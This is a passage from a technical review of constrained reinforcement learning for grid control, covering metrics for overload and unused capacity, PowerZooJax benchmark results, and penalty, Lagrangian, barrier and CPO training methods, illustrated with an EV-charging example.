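Most studies report violations only for the finished policy. This is enough when the controller learns in a simulator and stops learning before installation. If it learns on real equipment, overloads during training count too. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues started their learner with records from an existing charging rule, but in the single-transformer test it still caused more overload than that rule early in training. Violations can also grow during training, as they did for a cost-minimising learner in the PowerZooJax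 benchmark, described below.

### Measuring what goes unused

Delivered energy is the simplest measure of capacity use, but it depends on how many cars arrive, so it is comparable only between controllers tested on the same days. Total daily curtailment combines avoidable curtailment with curtailment that was unavoidable because the network was full. On transmission networks, unused capacity appears in the operating cost, but that cost includes only what someone has priced.

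Unserved demand is easy to overlook. In a PowerZooJax task on a 33-bus distribution network, the controller can cut or postpone the consumption of six flexible loads, and its reward is the negative of the energy lost in the wires. Pan and colleagues trained a controller with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy). The controller reduced losses from 2.89 to 1.94 MWh a day and almost eliminated voltage violations, but it did so by cutting about 17 MWh of consumption a day and postponing another 11 MWh. Cutting 17 MWh of consumption to save less than 1 MWh of losses is not worthwhile, but the reward does not penalise the cuts. A Lagrangian version of PPO did worse on both losses and voltage but cut much less consumption.

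The share of headroom used seems to measure waste directly, but it needs the right denominator. At 3 a.m. the houses might leave 80 kW free while the only connected car can draw 7 kW. Charging that car at full power uses 9% of the headroom, yet nobody is waiting. A better measure divides by the headroom that the cars could have used:

$$U=\frac{\sum_t \min(u_t,H_t)\,\Delta t}{\sum_t \min(H_t,D_t)\,\Delta t}$$

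Here $u_t$ is the charging power, $H_t$ the headroom and $D_t$ the most that the connected cars could draw. The minimum in the numerator keeps overloads from raising the score. If the headroom is 40 kW and the cars could draw 50 kW, a controller that sends 20 kW scores 50%. Even this score can be too harsh, because delaying charging does no harm when a car stays until morning.

Low loading alone is weak evidence that a controller is over-conservative, because demand may be low or another limit, such as voltage, may bind first. Malik nevertheless measures over-conservatism by how far the most heavily loaded line is from its limit. Proving that a controller is over-conservative requires a second one that had the same information and used more capacity while staying within the limits.

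Studies should also report violations per unit of energy delivered, because a controller that does little has few chances to break a limit. One learner tested by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues looked safe because it barely charged the cars, but per MWh delivered it overloaded about twenty times as much as their own controller. Total overload still needs to be reported, because it ages the transformer regardless of how much useful energy is delivered. Delivered energy should be reported too, because the ratio stays at zero for a controller that never charges.

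### Splitting the gap to the offline optimum

The offline optimum can serve as a reference even when no better controller has been found. *Press Start to Charge* (2026), which studies charging schedules, explains that an optimiser with full knowledge of future arrivals has every option a real-time controller has, plus others. The optimiser's result therefore bounds what any real-time controller can achieve. A controller that falls short of this bound is not necessarily flawed, because it has to act without knowing future arrivals.

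Suppose the headroom in the running example will be either 30 or 50 kW for the next hour, with equal chances, and no overload is allowed. An optimiser that knows which it will be delivers 40 kWh on average. The best controller without that knowledge has to send 30 kW. If the installed controller sends 20 kW, half of its 20 kWh gap comes from not knowing the future and half from the controller itself. In general,

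$$J_{\text{off}}-J(\pi)=\underbrace{\big(J_{\text{off}}-J_{\text{best}}\big)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\big(J_{\text{best}}-J(\pi)\big)}_{\text{controller}}$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ is the result of the best policy that uses only what is known at the time. A meter on the transformer could reduce the information part, and better training could reduce the controller part.

The difficulty is that $J_{\text{best}}$ is usually unknown. Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, derive an exact split for a battery that commits to a charging schedule a day ahead. Its profit $J(p,z)$ from schedule $z$ is linear in the prices $p$, so the expected profit depends only on the mean price $v$ given the available information. With $\Pi^\star(p)$ as the highest possible profit at prices $p$, the expected gap is

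$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi^\star(p)-\Pi^\star(v)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi^\star(v)-J(v,z)\big]$$

The first term in the formula is the information part and the second is the controller part. Neither can be negative, because choosing a schedule after seeing the prices is on average at least as good as choosing one for the mean price, and no schedule earns more than $\Pi^\star(v)$ at the mean price.

Methods tested on the same days with the same data have the same information part, so it cancels when two methods are compared. On 1,158 days of Indian market prices, a simple average of three statistical forecasts lost 47,000 rupees less per megawatt-year than the best forecast trained directly on trading decisions. This difference is about 0.7% of the profit with perfect foresight and comes entirely from the controller part.

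The formula works because the uncertain prices affect only the profit. Uncertain headroom also changes which schedules are allowed, so the split has to be found by experiment. One approach is to keep the same controller and change the information it receives. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) runs the same optimisation first with the actual load and solar output, then with the previous day's, and attributes the difference mainly to forecast error and limited information. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) warns that such differences depend on how far ahead the controller plans and how full its earlier decisions left the battery, as well as on forecast error.

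In *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026), further training reduced the gap to a reference optimiser by 36%, while random noise of up to 30% in the solar and demand forecasts increased it by only 3.75%. The controller measured the battery's true charge and replanned at every step, which corrected for much of the noise. Real forecast errors tend to persist for hours and would probably increase the gap more.

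Another approach is to give a learner information it would not normally have. In *Diffusion-Based Forecasting for Uncertainty-Aware Model Predictive Control* (2025), learners given the actual next 12 prices still did considerably worse than a planner that used forecasts. This suggests a weakness in the learners, though the planner looked three days ahead.

The offline optimum also has weaknesses as a reference. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that the bound from perfect information can be quite loose, and describes a way to tighten it by penalising the optimiser for using future information. The penalty is chosen to average zero for any policy that lacks this information. The optimiser's model may also be too simple. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues used one that ignores how charging slows as a battery fills up. When they replayed its schedules in the full simulator of a city district,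 the squared tracking error was on average 57% above the calculated value. A controller that breaks the limits can also beat the optimum, since sending 50 kW into 40 kW of headroom delivers more than any permitted schedule.

Some studies convert the gap into a score between a simple reference and the optimum. *Algorithmic Control Improves Residential Building Energy and EV Management* (2025) starts its scale at a rule that charges each car at full power on arrival, and PowerZooJax's *TSO* documentation starts at random actions. The starting point can greatly change a controller's score. If random actions deliver 100 kWh, a simple rule 300 kWh and the optimum 400 kWh, a controller that delivers 340 kWh scores 80% on the scale that starts at random actions and 40% on the scale that starts at the simple rule.

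### The trade-off frontier

The trade-off frontier is the set of achievable results in which violations cannot be cut without losing performance. In the notation of the CMDP, it is the curve

$$f(d)=\max_{\pi}\{J(\pi): J_C(\pi)\le d\}$$

for policies with the same information. Raising the budget $d$ can only help, so the curve never falls. It also has no dents. Both axes are averages, and an operator could toss a weighted coin each morning to choose between two controllers, which would give any average result on the straight line between theirs. A controller that does worse than such a mixture is not on the frontier.

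The back-off table in the previous section shows points on two such curves, one for each size of forecast error. Changing the margin or the penalty for a violation moves the controller along its curve, while halving the forecast error shifts the whole curve.

A controller can also do worse on both violations and unused capacity. Suppose that, with the larger forecast error of 5 kW, it sends 15 kW half the time and 34 kW the other half, for no good reason. It averages 24.5 kW and overloads the transformer about 5.8% of the time. Sending a steady 31.8 kW would deliver more energy and reduce the chance of overload to 5%. Adjusting the margin would not fix the erratic behaviour.

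Better forecasts can shift the frontier in practice. *The Impact of PV Generation Forecast and Multi-Objective Control Policy* (2026) reports that on sunny days, a microgrid controller that assumed past solar output would repeat charged its battery only modestly and left much of the surplus unused. With a neural network's forecast instead, the controller managed charging more effectively, apart from small timing errors during the largest surpluses. The gain is not guaranteed, since in the study of residential batteries, adding a weather forecast changed the share of the possible improvement that the controller captured by between −1 and +6 percentage points.

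A more accurate forecast can even lead to a worse decision. Mukherjee and Panda give an example in which a battery can buy at a price of 5 and sell at 10, with trading costs of 4. The forecast prices are 7 and 14. Both are too high, but the difference between them exceeds the trading costs, so the battery trades and earns 1. Prices cannot legally exceed 10, so the operator cuts the forecast to 7 and 10. The mean squared error falls from 10 to 2, but the predicted difference no longer covers the trading costs, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

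The value of a margin also depends on how accurate the forecast is, and testing with perfect forecasts shows only the margin's cost. In *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025), requirements on the charge left in a battery at the end of each planning period raised costs when forecasts were perfect. With realistic forecasts, the most cautious requirement gave the standard controller its lowest costs, because stored energy covered unexpected demand that would otherwise have raised the microgrid's peak-demand charges.

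If one method has fewer violations and another delivers more energy, a single test of each cannot show which is better, because the two results may be points on the same trade-off frontier. A fair comparison requires adjusting the margins until both methods have the same level of violations, then comparing the energy delivered.

### Cost and overloads in PowerZooJax

Pan and colleagues compared two learned controllers and two simple rules on PowerZooJax's transmission task, which involves scheduling 54 generators in half-hour steps. Plain PPO minimises operating cost. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for line overloads and reserve shortfalls and adjusts the size of that penalty during training. The merit-order rule switches on the cheapest generators first until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve, ignoring line limits. The other rule keeps every generator on. Each learned controller was trained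 five times on British demand from April to December 2025, and the routine test used days from January to March 2026.

| Controller | Cost per day | Steps short of reserve | Steps with line overload | Same, line ratings cut to 85% | Same, demand up 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58M | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89M | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50M | 0% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
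| All generators on | £4.34M | 0% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

No controller meets the task's requirement of zero violations. In the routine test, the more expensive controllers overload lines less often, but each further reduction costs more. Switching from PPO to merit order costs about £57,000 a day for each percentage-point reduction in steps with overloaded lines. The figure rises to about £94,000 for switching from merit order to PPO-Lagrangian, and to about £340,000 for switching from PPO-Lagrangian to keeping everything switched on.

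The share of steps with an overload understates the difference between the two learners. PPO overloads lines six times as often as PPO-Lagrangian, but its total overload is about 140 times as large. Adding up the megawatts above each line's limit over the 48 half-hours of a day gives 248 for PPO and 1.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, or roughly 124 and 0.9 MWh. PPO's overload also varies greatly from day to day, exceeding ten times the mean on some of the worst days.

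PPO's cost is 45% below that of merit order, partly because its reward counts only fuel, start-up and no-load costs (the cost of keeping a generator running before it produces anything), so training doesn't reward it for holding reserve or running extra generators to relieve a line. Missing reserve can hardly explain the whole difference, since PPO is short of reserve in only 7% of steps. PPO may also have found combinations of generators that are cheaper to start and keep running than those merit order picks. Pan and colleagues don't break down the cost or report unserved demand, so the size of each effect is unknown.

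The choice of which generators to run probably causes most of the overloads too. In each step, an optimiser sets the running generators' final output under constraints that include line limits. Lines should therefore overload mainly when too few generators, or the wrong ones, are on for any dispatch to meet these constraints. Keeping every generator on still leaves overloads in 3.5% of steps, either because no dispatch meets the constraints or because the optimiser, which stops after 200 iterations, has not found one.

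In the routine test, merit order beats any mixture of PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on cost and line overloads, but it is no longer on the frontier in the stress test that cuts line ratings to 85%. There, an operator who used PPO on 32% of days and PPO-Lagrangian on the rest would pay the same average cost as with merit order. Lines would overload in 26% of steps instead of 34%, although reserve shortfalls would rise from 1.0% to 1.7% of steps. Keeping every generator on also becomes better value, at about £80,000 per percentage point avoided relative to PPO-Lagrangian.

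PPO-Lagrangian costs £0.61 million a day more than merit order but breaks fewer limits, so these results do not show whether it is over-conservative. Determining that would require comparing it with a schedule optimised under the same limits and with the same two-hour demand forecast.

The worst-performing method is easier to identify in the benchmark's 141-bus task. The task is to control four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads to reduce losses while keeping voltages between 0.94 and 1.06 times nominal. The learning methods use a version of PPO for multiple controllers. Voltages almost never left the band under any method, even with all the devices idle, so Pan and colleagues repeated the test with a band of 0.96 to 1.04.

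| Controller | Average losses | Steps per day outside the narrower band (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices idle | 0.2052 MW | 8.73 |
| Local voltage rule | 0.2031 MW | 5.97 |
| Plain learner | 0.1974 MW | 4.91 |
| Lagrangian learner | 0.2051 MW | 7.94 |

The Lagrangian learner had higher losses and removed fewer violations than both the plain learner and a simple rule in which devices respond to their local voltage. However, the plain learner's reward already included a voltage penalty, and doubling that penalty made practically no difference. The plain learner reduced losses mainly by coordinating reactive power, which can also raise low voltages. The Lagrangian learner used its devices less, possibly because it applied a single multiplier to voltage, line and device violations. A penalty for pushing batteries past their storage limits could therefore have discouraged useful actions as well.

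### Common faults in reported results

Running a controller that does nothing is a simple test of whether a limit matters. In the 141-bus task with the normal band, doing nothing produces no violations, so a learner that also produces none has not shown that it can prevent them. In the 33-bus task, doing nothing leaves an average of 0.21 buses outside the band at each step, so a lower count is evidence that the learner is reducing violations.

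Averages can hide badly served users. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues divide each car's charge at departure by the expected charge, cap the result at 1 and average over all cars. In their city district, the existing charging rule scores 0.959, but 24% of the cars left with less than 95% of the expected charge, and the car at the 5th percentile had only 78%. Studies should therefore report a low percentile and the share of cars below a threshold alongside any average.

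The number of training runs limits what a test can establish, however many days it covers. In PowerZooJax's market task, five generating companies learn how to bid. Their total profit averaged £395,000 a day over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from £291,000 to £500,000. Bidding with a fixed medium markup earned £303,000, which lies inside that interval. Pan and colleagues report a difference with p < 0.0001, but their test treats 150 pairs of days as separate observations, although only five policies produced them. With one observation per training run, a two-sided test of the same kind could not give a p-value below 0.06.

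Comparisons also suffer when only the new method is set up carefully. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues say they tuned none of their baselines, and they attribute one learner's poor service to its configuration rather than the method. In the PowerZooJax transmission task, PPO-Lagrangian used a learning rate one-sixth of plain PPO's, so the constraint is not the only difference between them. Mukherjee and Panda retrained their five decision-trained forecasts with 13 times as many steps to check whether short training explained their poor results. The simplest variant's losses in the validation year fell by 30%, but on the 1,158 test days all five still did worse than the average of the statistical forecasts.

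## Training with penalties, multipliers and trust regions

In the transmission test by Pan and colleagues, the learner penalized for violations overloaded lines far less often than plain PPO, but its schedules cost more than twice as much. How a training method penalizes violations strongly affects whether a controller exceeds the limit or stays below it. The running example is simple enough to show this with exact numbers.

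### A fixed price for overload

The simplest method is a fixed penalty for each overload. Take the running example with its uncertain headroom $H$ (normally distributed, with mean 40 kW and standard deviation 5 kW), and let $u$ be the power sent to the cars. Suppose each kW delivered earns 1 point and each kW of overload costs $\lambda$ points. The expected reward is

$$R(u)=u-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u-H,\,0)\big]$$

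Sending one more kW earns 1 point. If no headroom is left, which happens with probability $\Pr(H<u)$, it also adds 1 kW of overload. At the best $u$ the two effects balance:

$$\frac{dR}{du}=1-\lambda\Pr(H<u)=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr(H<u)=\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

A penalty weight of 20 therefore gives a 5% chance of overload, and a weight of 1,000 gives 0.1%. Choosing the weight sets the margin, and these two weights produce the same back-offs, 8.2 and 15.5 kW, as the earlier chance constraints.

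| Price per kW of overload | Chance of overload | Power for the cars | Expected overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40.0 kW | 2.0 kW |
| 5 | 20% | 35.8 kW | 0.56 kW |
| 20 | 5% | 31.8 kW | 0.10 kW |
| 100 | 1% | 28.4 kW | 0.017 kW |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 24.5 kW | 0.0014 kW |

With a penalty weight of 1 or less, the best policy charges every car at full power. This result does not depend on the normal distribution. A penalty also avoids the unused capacity that a constant back-off leaves at night, because a controller that can detect when forecasts are more accurate will shrink its margin in those hours.

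The chance of overload also depends on the reward for each delivered kW. If that reward is 2 points, a penalty of 20 gives a 10% chance of overload. If the reward is based on squared tracking error, as in the vehicle-charging problem of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, an extra kW adds less reward as the power approaches the purchased profile, so the same penalty produces different margins at different hours.

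A high penalty $\lambda$ makes it harder for a learner to find the best power $u$ from samples. In most steps, a slightly higher $u$ earns slightly more, but in the rare steps with an overload it loses $\lambda-1$ times that amount. At the best power, these effects average to zero, with a variance of $\lambda-1$. Estimating the slope of the average reward with the same accuracy therefore takes about 53 times as many samples at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ as at $\lambda = 20$.

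Many learners explore by varying their actions at random during training, which makes the resulting controller more cautious. If this adds a standard deviation of 5 kW to the power sent, the best average power with a penalty weight of 20 falls from 31.8 to 28.4 kW, because the margin has to cover the random variation as well as the forecast error. If the operator switches the variation off after training, the controller overloads the transformer 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

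Raising a penalty can abruptly turn too little caution into too much. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty factor of 1, the robot earned high rewards but heavily violated the safety constraint. With a factor of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. This is probably because a robot that cannot yet run earns little by moving, so standing still is its best choice early in training. A charging controller could likewise settle on doing nothing.

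### Summed penalties and conditional rewards

A designer can also withhold the reward altogether when a limit is broken. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, compared this conditional reward with a summed penalty. Their controllers see the state of a grid and set its generators in a single step. The summed version is

$$R_{\text{sum}}=-J(s)-P(s),\qquad P(s)=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\,v_c$$

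where $J$ is here the operating cost to be minimised, $v_c$ is the size of the violation of limit $c$, and $\alpha_c$ is its price. The conditional version is

$$R_{\text{cond}}=\begin{cases}-J(s)+k & \text{if all limits hold}\\-P(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The offset $k$ should make every valid state score higher than every invalid one. Wolgast and Nieße sampled 1,000 random states and actions and based $k$ on either the mean or the worst cost in the sample.

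The two test problems differ in how much reducing costs conflicts with staying within grid limits. VoltageControl sets the reactive power of five generators on a 59-node network to reduce losses and reactive-power payments. Among random actions, smaller violations tended to go with lower costs (correlation 0.78). EcoDispatch sets the output of 42 generators on a 372-node network, where cheaper actions tended to violate limits more (correlation −0.42). The team trained each variant ten times with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and tested it on 6,720 unseen grid states.

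In both problems, the basic summed penalty gave the lowest costs and the most violations. The conditional reward with the worst-case offset gave the highest costs and usually the fewest violations, but two of its ten EcoDispatch runs broke limits in 26% and 69% of the test states. Two variants fell between these extremes, and their ranking depended on the problem. In VoltageControl, a tenfold summed penalty had lower costs and fewer violations than the conditional reward with the mean offset. In EcoDispatch, both nearly eliminated violations (0.126% and 0.097% of states), but the conditional reward gave lower costs and varied less between runs.

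A conditional reward still requires someone to choose a penalty for violations, because the offset acts as one. Suppose the controller in the running example earns $u+k$ points in a step without overload and nothing in a step with one. With $k=0$, its best choice is 32.8 kW, with a 7.5% chance of overload. With $k=100$, the best choice falls to 29.2 kW and the chance of overload to 1.5%, and with $k=1{,}000$ they fall to 25.2 kW and 0.15%. The controller loses more points per violation when the offset is larger, which fits the high costs that Wolgast and Nieße found with the worst-case offset.

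*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) treats the two rewards as the ends of a continuous range and uses a search program to choose a point on it. The program also chose ten other features of the training set-up, such as the mix of training data and the measurements the controller receives. For each of five grid problems, it tried 100 designs with three short training runs each and kept those that no other design beat on both cost and violations. The design recommended in the 2024 study, tried with five penalty weights, never did better than this set.

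In the load-shedding problem, where the controller cuts demand as cheaply as possible to relieve the network, all five penalty weights led to almost the same result, with low costs and many violations. The most cautious designs from the search produced 7% more valid solutions than a conventional solver. Wolgast and Nieße attribute the difference to these designs' training data, which included a larger share of randomly generated grid states. Increasing the penalty for violations has little effect if the relevant states are rare in training.

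As expected, a higher penalty weight reduced violations and raised costs across all five problems. For each measure of performance, only two to five of the 15 design choices had a statistically significant effect. The analysis included 60 tests at the 5% level, so about three would have appeared significant by chance even if no choice mattered.

How well the selected designs performed also depended on the learning algorithm. The search had used DDPG, and when Wolgast and Nieße retrained the chosen economic-dispatch design with soft actor-critic, the controller satisfied the limits almost perfectly but had the highest costs of the four combinations of design and algorithm. An engineer who changes the algorithm therefore has to recheck the trade-off between constraint satisfaction and cost.

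### Letting training find the price

Engineers often know how much violation they can accept but not which price would produce it. The Lagrangian method starts from the budget $d$ and searches for the price. It rewrites the CMDP as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big[J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big]$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimisation can make the expression as low as it likes by raising $\lambda$, so such a policy can't be the answer. If a policy stays under the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and only the reward counts. The solution is a saddle point, where a change in the policy cannot raise the expression and a change in the multiplier cannot lower it. Training approaches it by repeating three steps:

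1. Run the current policy for a batch of simulated days and average the cost, which gives an estimate $\hat J_C$.
2. Change the multiplier in proportion to the excess: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+K_I(\hat J_C-d)\big)$.
3. Move the policy's parameters a small step in the direction $(\nabla J-\lambda\nabla J_C)/(1+\lambda)$.

The division by $1+\lambda$ keeps the steps from growing with the multiplier. It comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020).

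In the running example, a budget of 0.104 kW of expected overload leads to a final multiplier of 20 and 31.8 kW of charging for the cars. The multiplier is the slope of the trade-off frontier at that point, so raising the budget by 0.01 kW would allow about 0.2 kW more charging.

The multiplier reacts late because it adds up past excesses. It keeps rising as long as the overload is above the budget, even if the policy is already improving, and it peaks when the overload falls to the budget. By then the multiplier is too large, so the policy pushes the overload further below the budget than necessary. The multiplier then falls until the overload is above the budget again. Stooke and colleagues found such swings, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. The multiplier lagged the constrained quantity by about a quarter of a cycle.

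Small budgets make this worse because the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. Suppose $K_I$ is 0.1 and the untrained controller sends 50 kW, which causes about 10 kW of overload on average. The multiplier rises by about 1 per update. If it has reached 60 by the time the policy has adjusted, the controller sends 29.4 kW instead of 31.8 kW. The overload can't be negative, so it can be at most 0.104 kW under budget, and the multiplier falls by at most about 0.01 per update. The multiplier takes at least 3,800 updates to return to 20, and if training ends before then, the controller remains too cautious.

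Starting with a high multiplier has a similar effect. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the controllers respected the limit but received substantially less reward. A multiplier that has come down can also be too low later in training. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, costs were acceptable until the robot learned to run at about iteration 350. They then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

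### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues explain the swings with an equation from physics. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters and $g(x)=J_C-d$ the excess over the budget. If both the policy and the multiplier change continuously, the policy follows

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\alpha\,g(x)\,\nabla g(x)=0$$

This resembles the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and $\alpha$, the learning rate of the multiplier, sets the strength of the pull. The matrix $A$ depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost and acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings back and forth across the budget.

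Adding a term to the multiplier in proportion to the current excess, with strength $\beta$, changes the friction to $A+\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$. The added matrix slows any movement that changes the cost and leaves other movements alone. In practice, the method computes the multiplier as engineers compute the output of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

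Here $\Delta_k$ is the latest excess over the budget, $I_k$ is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as a violation occurs and lowers it as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if it is still under budget. The integral term is still needed because only it can hold the multiplier up once the excess is zero.

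In tests with simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the proportional term removed most of the swings. It also combined high reward with low total violation during training in ways that no setting of the plain method matched. A much larger $K_I$ removed the swings too, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

The right settings depend on units, because if the reward is multiplied by 10, the multiplier must be 10 times larger too. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the constraint gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically when rewards differed by a factor of 100. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the running total of excesses grows quickly if the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, and replaces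 it with a weighted average of recent excesses. This lets the multiplier fall sooner, but once violations stop, the average decays to zero and the multiplier falls with it. The policy therefore has to stay slightly over the limit to keep the multiplier up.

In vehicle charging, Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use the proportional and integral terms and update the multipliers once per group of simulated days. The same setting worked on both of their test networks, although a fixed pair of multipliers found by trial and error could perform as well (see the vehicle-charging case below).

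### What happens with a budget of zero

Standard convergence results for multipliers assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly under the budget. No policy can do this when the budget is zero, because overload is never negative. The excess at each update is then zero or positive, so the running total never falls.

In the running example, the multiplier rises forever because the chance of overload is $1/\lambda$, which no finite $\lambda$ brings to zero. If $K_I$ is 0.1 and the policy adapts perfectly to each new multiplier, $\lambda$ reaches 20 after about 900 updates, 100 after about 28,000 and 1,000 after about 3.5 million. At these points the cars get 31.8, 28.4 and 24.5 kW. The margin therefore depends on the length of training and the multiplier's learning rate, so two teams with the same budget of zero can end up with quite different controllers.

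Finite penalties can suffice if the controller can observe the headroom. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues give their controller an estimate of the current household load. They set the overload budget to zero and measure overload against a limit slightly below the real one, so a policy that meets the budget leaves some slack below the real limit. They also penalize only overload that less charging could have prevented.

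The multiplier used by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues can settle only if the controller can bring the penalized overload to zero. The controller corrects the commands of an existing charging rule. If the allowed corrections are too small to cancel a command completely, some overload may be unavoidable, in which case the multiplier climbs to its cap. They treat such a climb as a sign that the target cannot be met. In their main tests, the multipliers for overload stayed below the cap.

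Reporting only the final controller hides this problem. A plot of the multiplier over training would show whether it had levelled off or was still rising when training stopped. If it was still rising, a small positive budget with an explicit back-off gives more control over the margin.

### Charging before the limit is reached

The plain multiplier starts to rise only after costs have exceeded the budget. A barrier method instead charges a policy for getting close. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, subtract the following term from the objective, where $g=J_C-d$ is negative for a policy under the budget:

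$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2ex]\tau g-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The slope of this function is the added penalty per unit of constraint cost. As the policy's slack shrinks, the slope rises as $1/(\tau|g|)$ until it reaches $\tau$, where it stays. With $\tau=20$ and overload in kW, the slope is 0.5 when the slack is 0.1 kW, 5 when it is 0.01 kW and 20 when it is 0.0025 kW or less. An ordinary logarithmic barrier rises to infinity at the budget and is undefined for a policy that is already over it.

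Yang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots with speed limits, using six training runs for each. The table compares it with TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with limits on the size of each policy update. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Cost limit | Lagrangian: cost | Lagrangian: return | Barrier: cost | Barrier: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
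| Hopper | 250 | 259 ± 40 | 1,307 | 239 ± 3 | 1,342 |
| Walker | 333 | 295 ± 61 | 2,785 | 313 ± 18 | 3,572 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 3,444 | 449 ± 8 | 3,752 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 3,303 | 432 ± 16 | 3,747 |

The Lagrangian learner was over the limit on average for three robots and 11% under it for the fourth. The barrier method stayed 3% to 6% under every limit and still earned more reward, so the benefit of its steadiness outweighed the loss from the unused budget. The barrier may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also gives the learner a bonus for exploring near the limit.

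The limits in these tests are in the hundreds, but grid problems commonly have budgets of zero. No policy has any slack under a zero budget, so the barrier reduces to a fixed penalty weight of $\tau$ and the method would lose its main advantage. Even with a positive budget, $\tau$ must be at least as large as the penalty weight needed to meet that budget. In the running example, a $\tau$ of 10 would leave the controller over its budget of 0.104 kW.

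Another way to penalize a controller before a violation is to change the cost function. Achiam and colleagues added to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. A charging controller trained this way would be penalized as soon as an overload became likely. In the robot tests, this addition almost completely offset the violations that their method's approximations caused.

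### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), tries to keep every policy near the budget throughout training. It computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update, so there is no running total to react late. An update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy, with parameters $\theta_k$, and estimate its excess cost $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$, the gradient $q$ of the reward and the gradient $b$ of the cost.
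2. Define a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for these estimates to be useful. Closeness is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ, and it may not exceed $\delta$.
3. Find the step with the largest gain in reward that stays in the trust region and meets the budget according to a linear approximation of the cost.
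4. Shorten the step if the sampled data show that it would break the budget or leave the trust region.

The third step solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;q^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. CPO estimates the reward and cost of a new policy from data collected with the old one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such estimates have the correct value and slope at the current policy. They become less accurate further away, which is why the steps have to be short.

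Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $\epsilon_C$ is about 1,400. If one step can change the expected overload by 1 kWh, the bound allows 1,400 kWh over the budget, which is too loose to be useful to a grid engineer. CPO did much better than the bound guarantees in the robot tests. In the two simplest tasks it held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the Lagrangian method often went over or under.

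### Recovery steps that end in inaction

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

In the running example, suppose the policy varies its power with a standard deviation of 2 kW around a mean $u$. With $\delta=0.01$, an update can change the mean by at most 0.28 kW. A controller that starts at 50 kW is far over a budget of 0.104 kW, so CPO lowers the power by 0.28 kW at a time. At about 31.3 kW a normal step can meet the budget, and the controller settles near 31.0 kW, a little below 31.8 kW because the margin also has to cover the random variation.

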